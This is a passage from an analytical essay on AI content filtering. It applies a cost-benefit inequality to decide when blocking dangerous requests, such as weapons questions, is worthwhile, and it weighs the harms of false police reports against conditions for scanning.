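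For weapons and cyberattacks, the argument rests on the size of the harm. A filter that only blocks requests does more good than harm if

*br*(1 − *m*)*H* > (1 − *b*)*fC*

Here *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall, *f* the false-positive rate and *m* the share of blocked people who find equivalent help elsewhere. *H* is the average harm from answering one dangerous request, and *C* is the average loss from blocking a harmless one. With the figures used earlier (*b* = 0.01%, *r* = 90%, *f* = 1% and *m* = 80%), *H* has to be roughly 560 times *C*. If only 30% of blocked people found equivalent help elsewhere, 160 times would be enough.

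Wrongly blocking a question about bread or Python wastes a minute of the user's time, while help with a biological weapon could kill many people, so a filter that blocks weapons questions easily passes this test even if it makes many errors. A filter for a vaguer category, such as "suspicious" coding questions, might not pass, because most answers to those questions do no harm. The formula also leaves out the people who stop asking questions and the risk that someone later widens the filter.

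Reporting people to the police changes *C* completely. A false report can lead to a search of someone's home, the loss of their accounts and months under suspicion, as happened to the father in San Francisco and some relay operators. At a precision of 0.9%, about 111 people would face that risk for each correct report. The German Bar Association's conditions for scanning are a concrete suspicion, a judge's order, named suspects and known material. These conditions would remove most of the errors, but they would also rule out searching an inference network for dangerous prompts from people whom nobody yet suspects.
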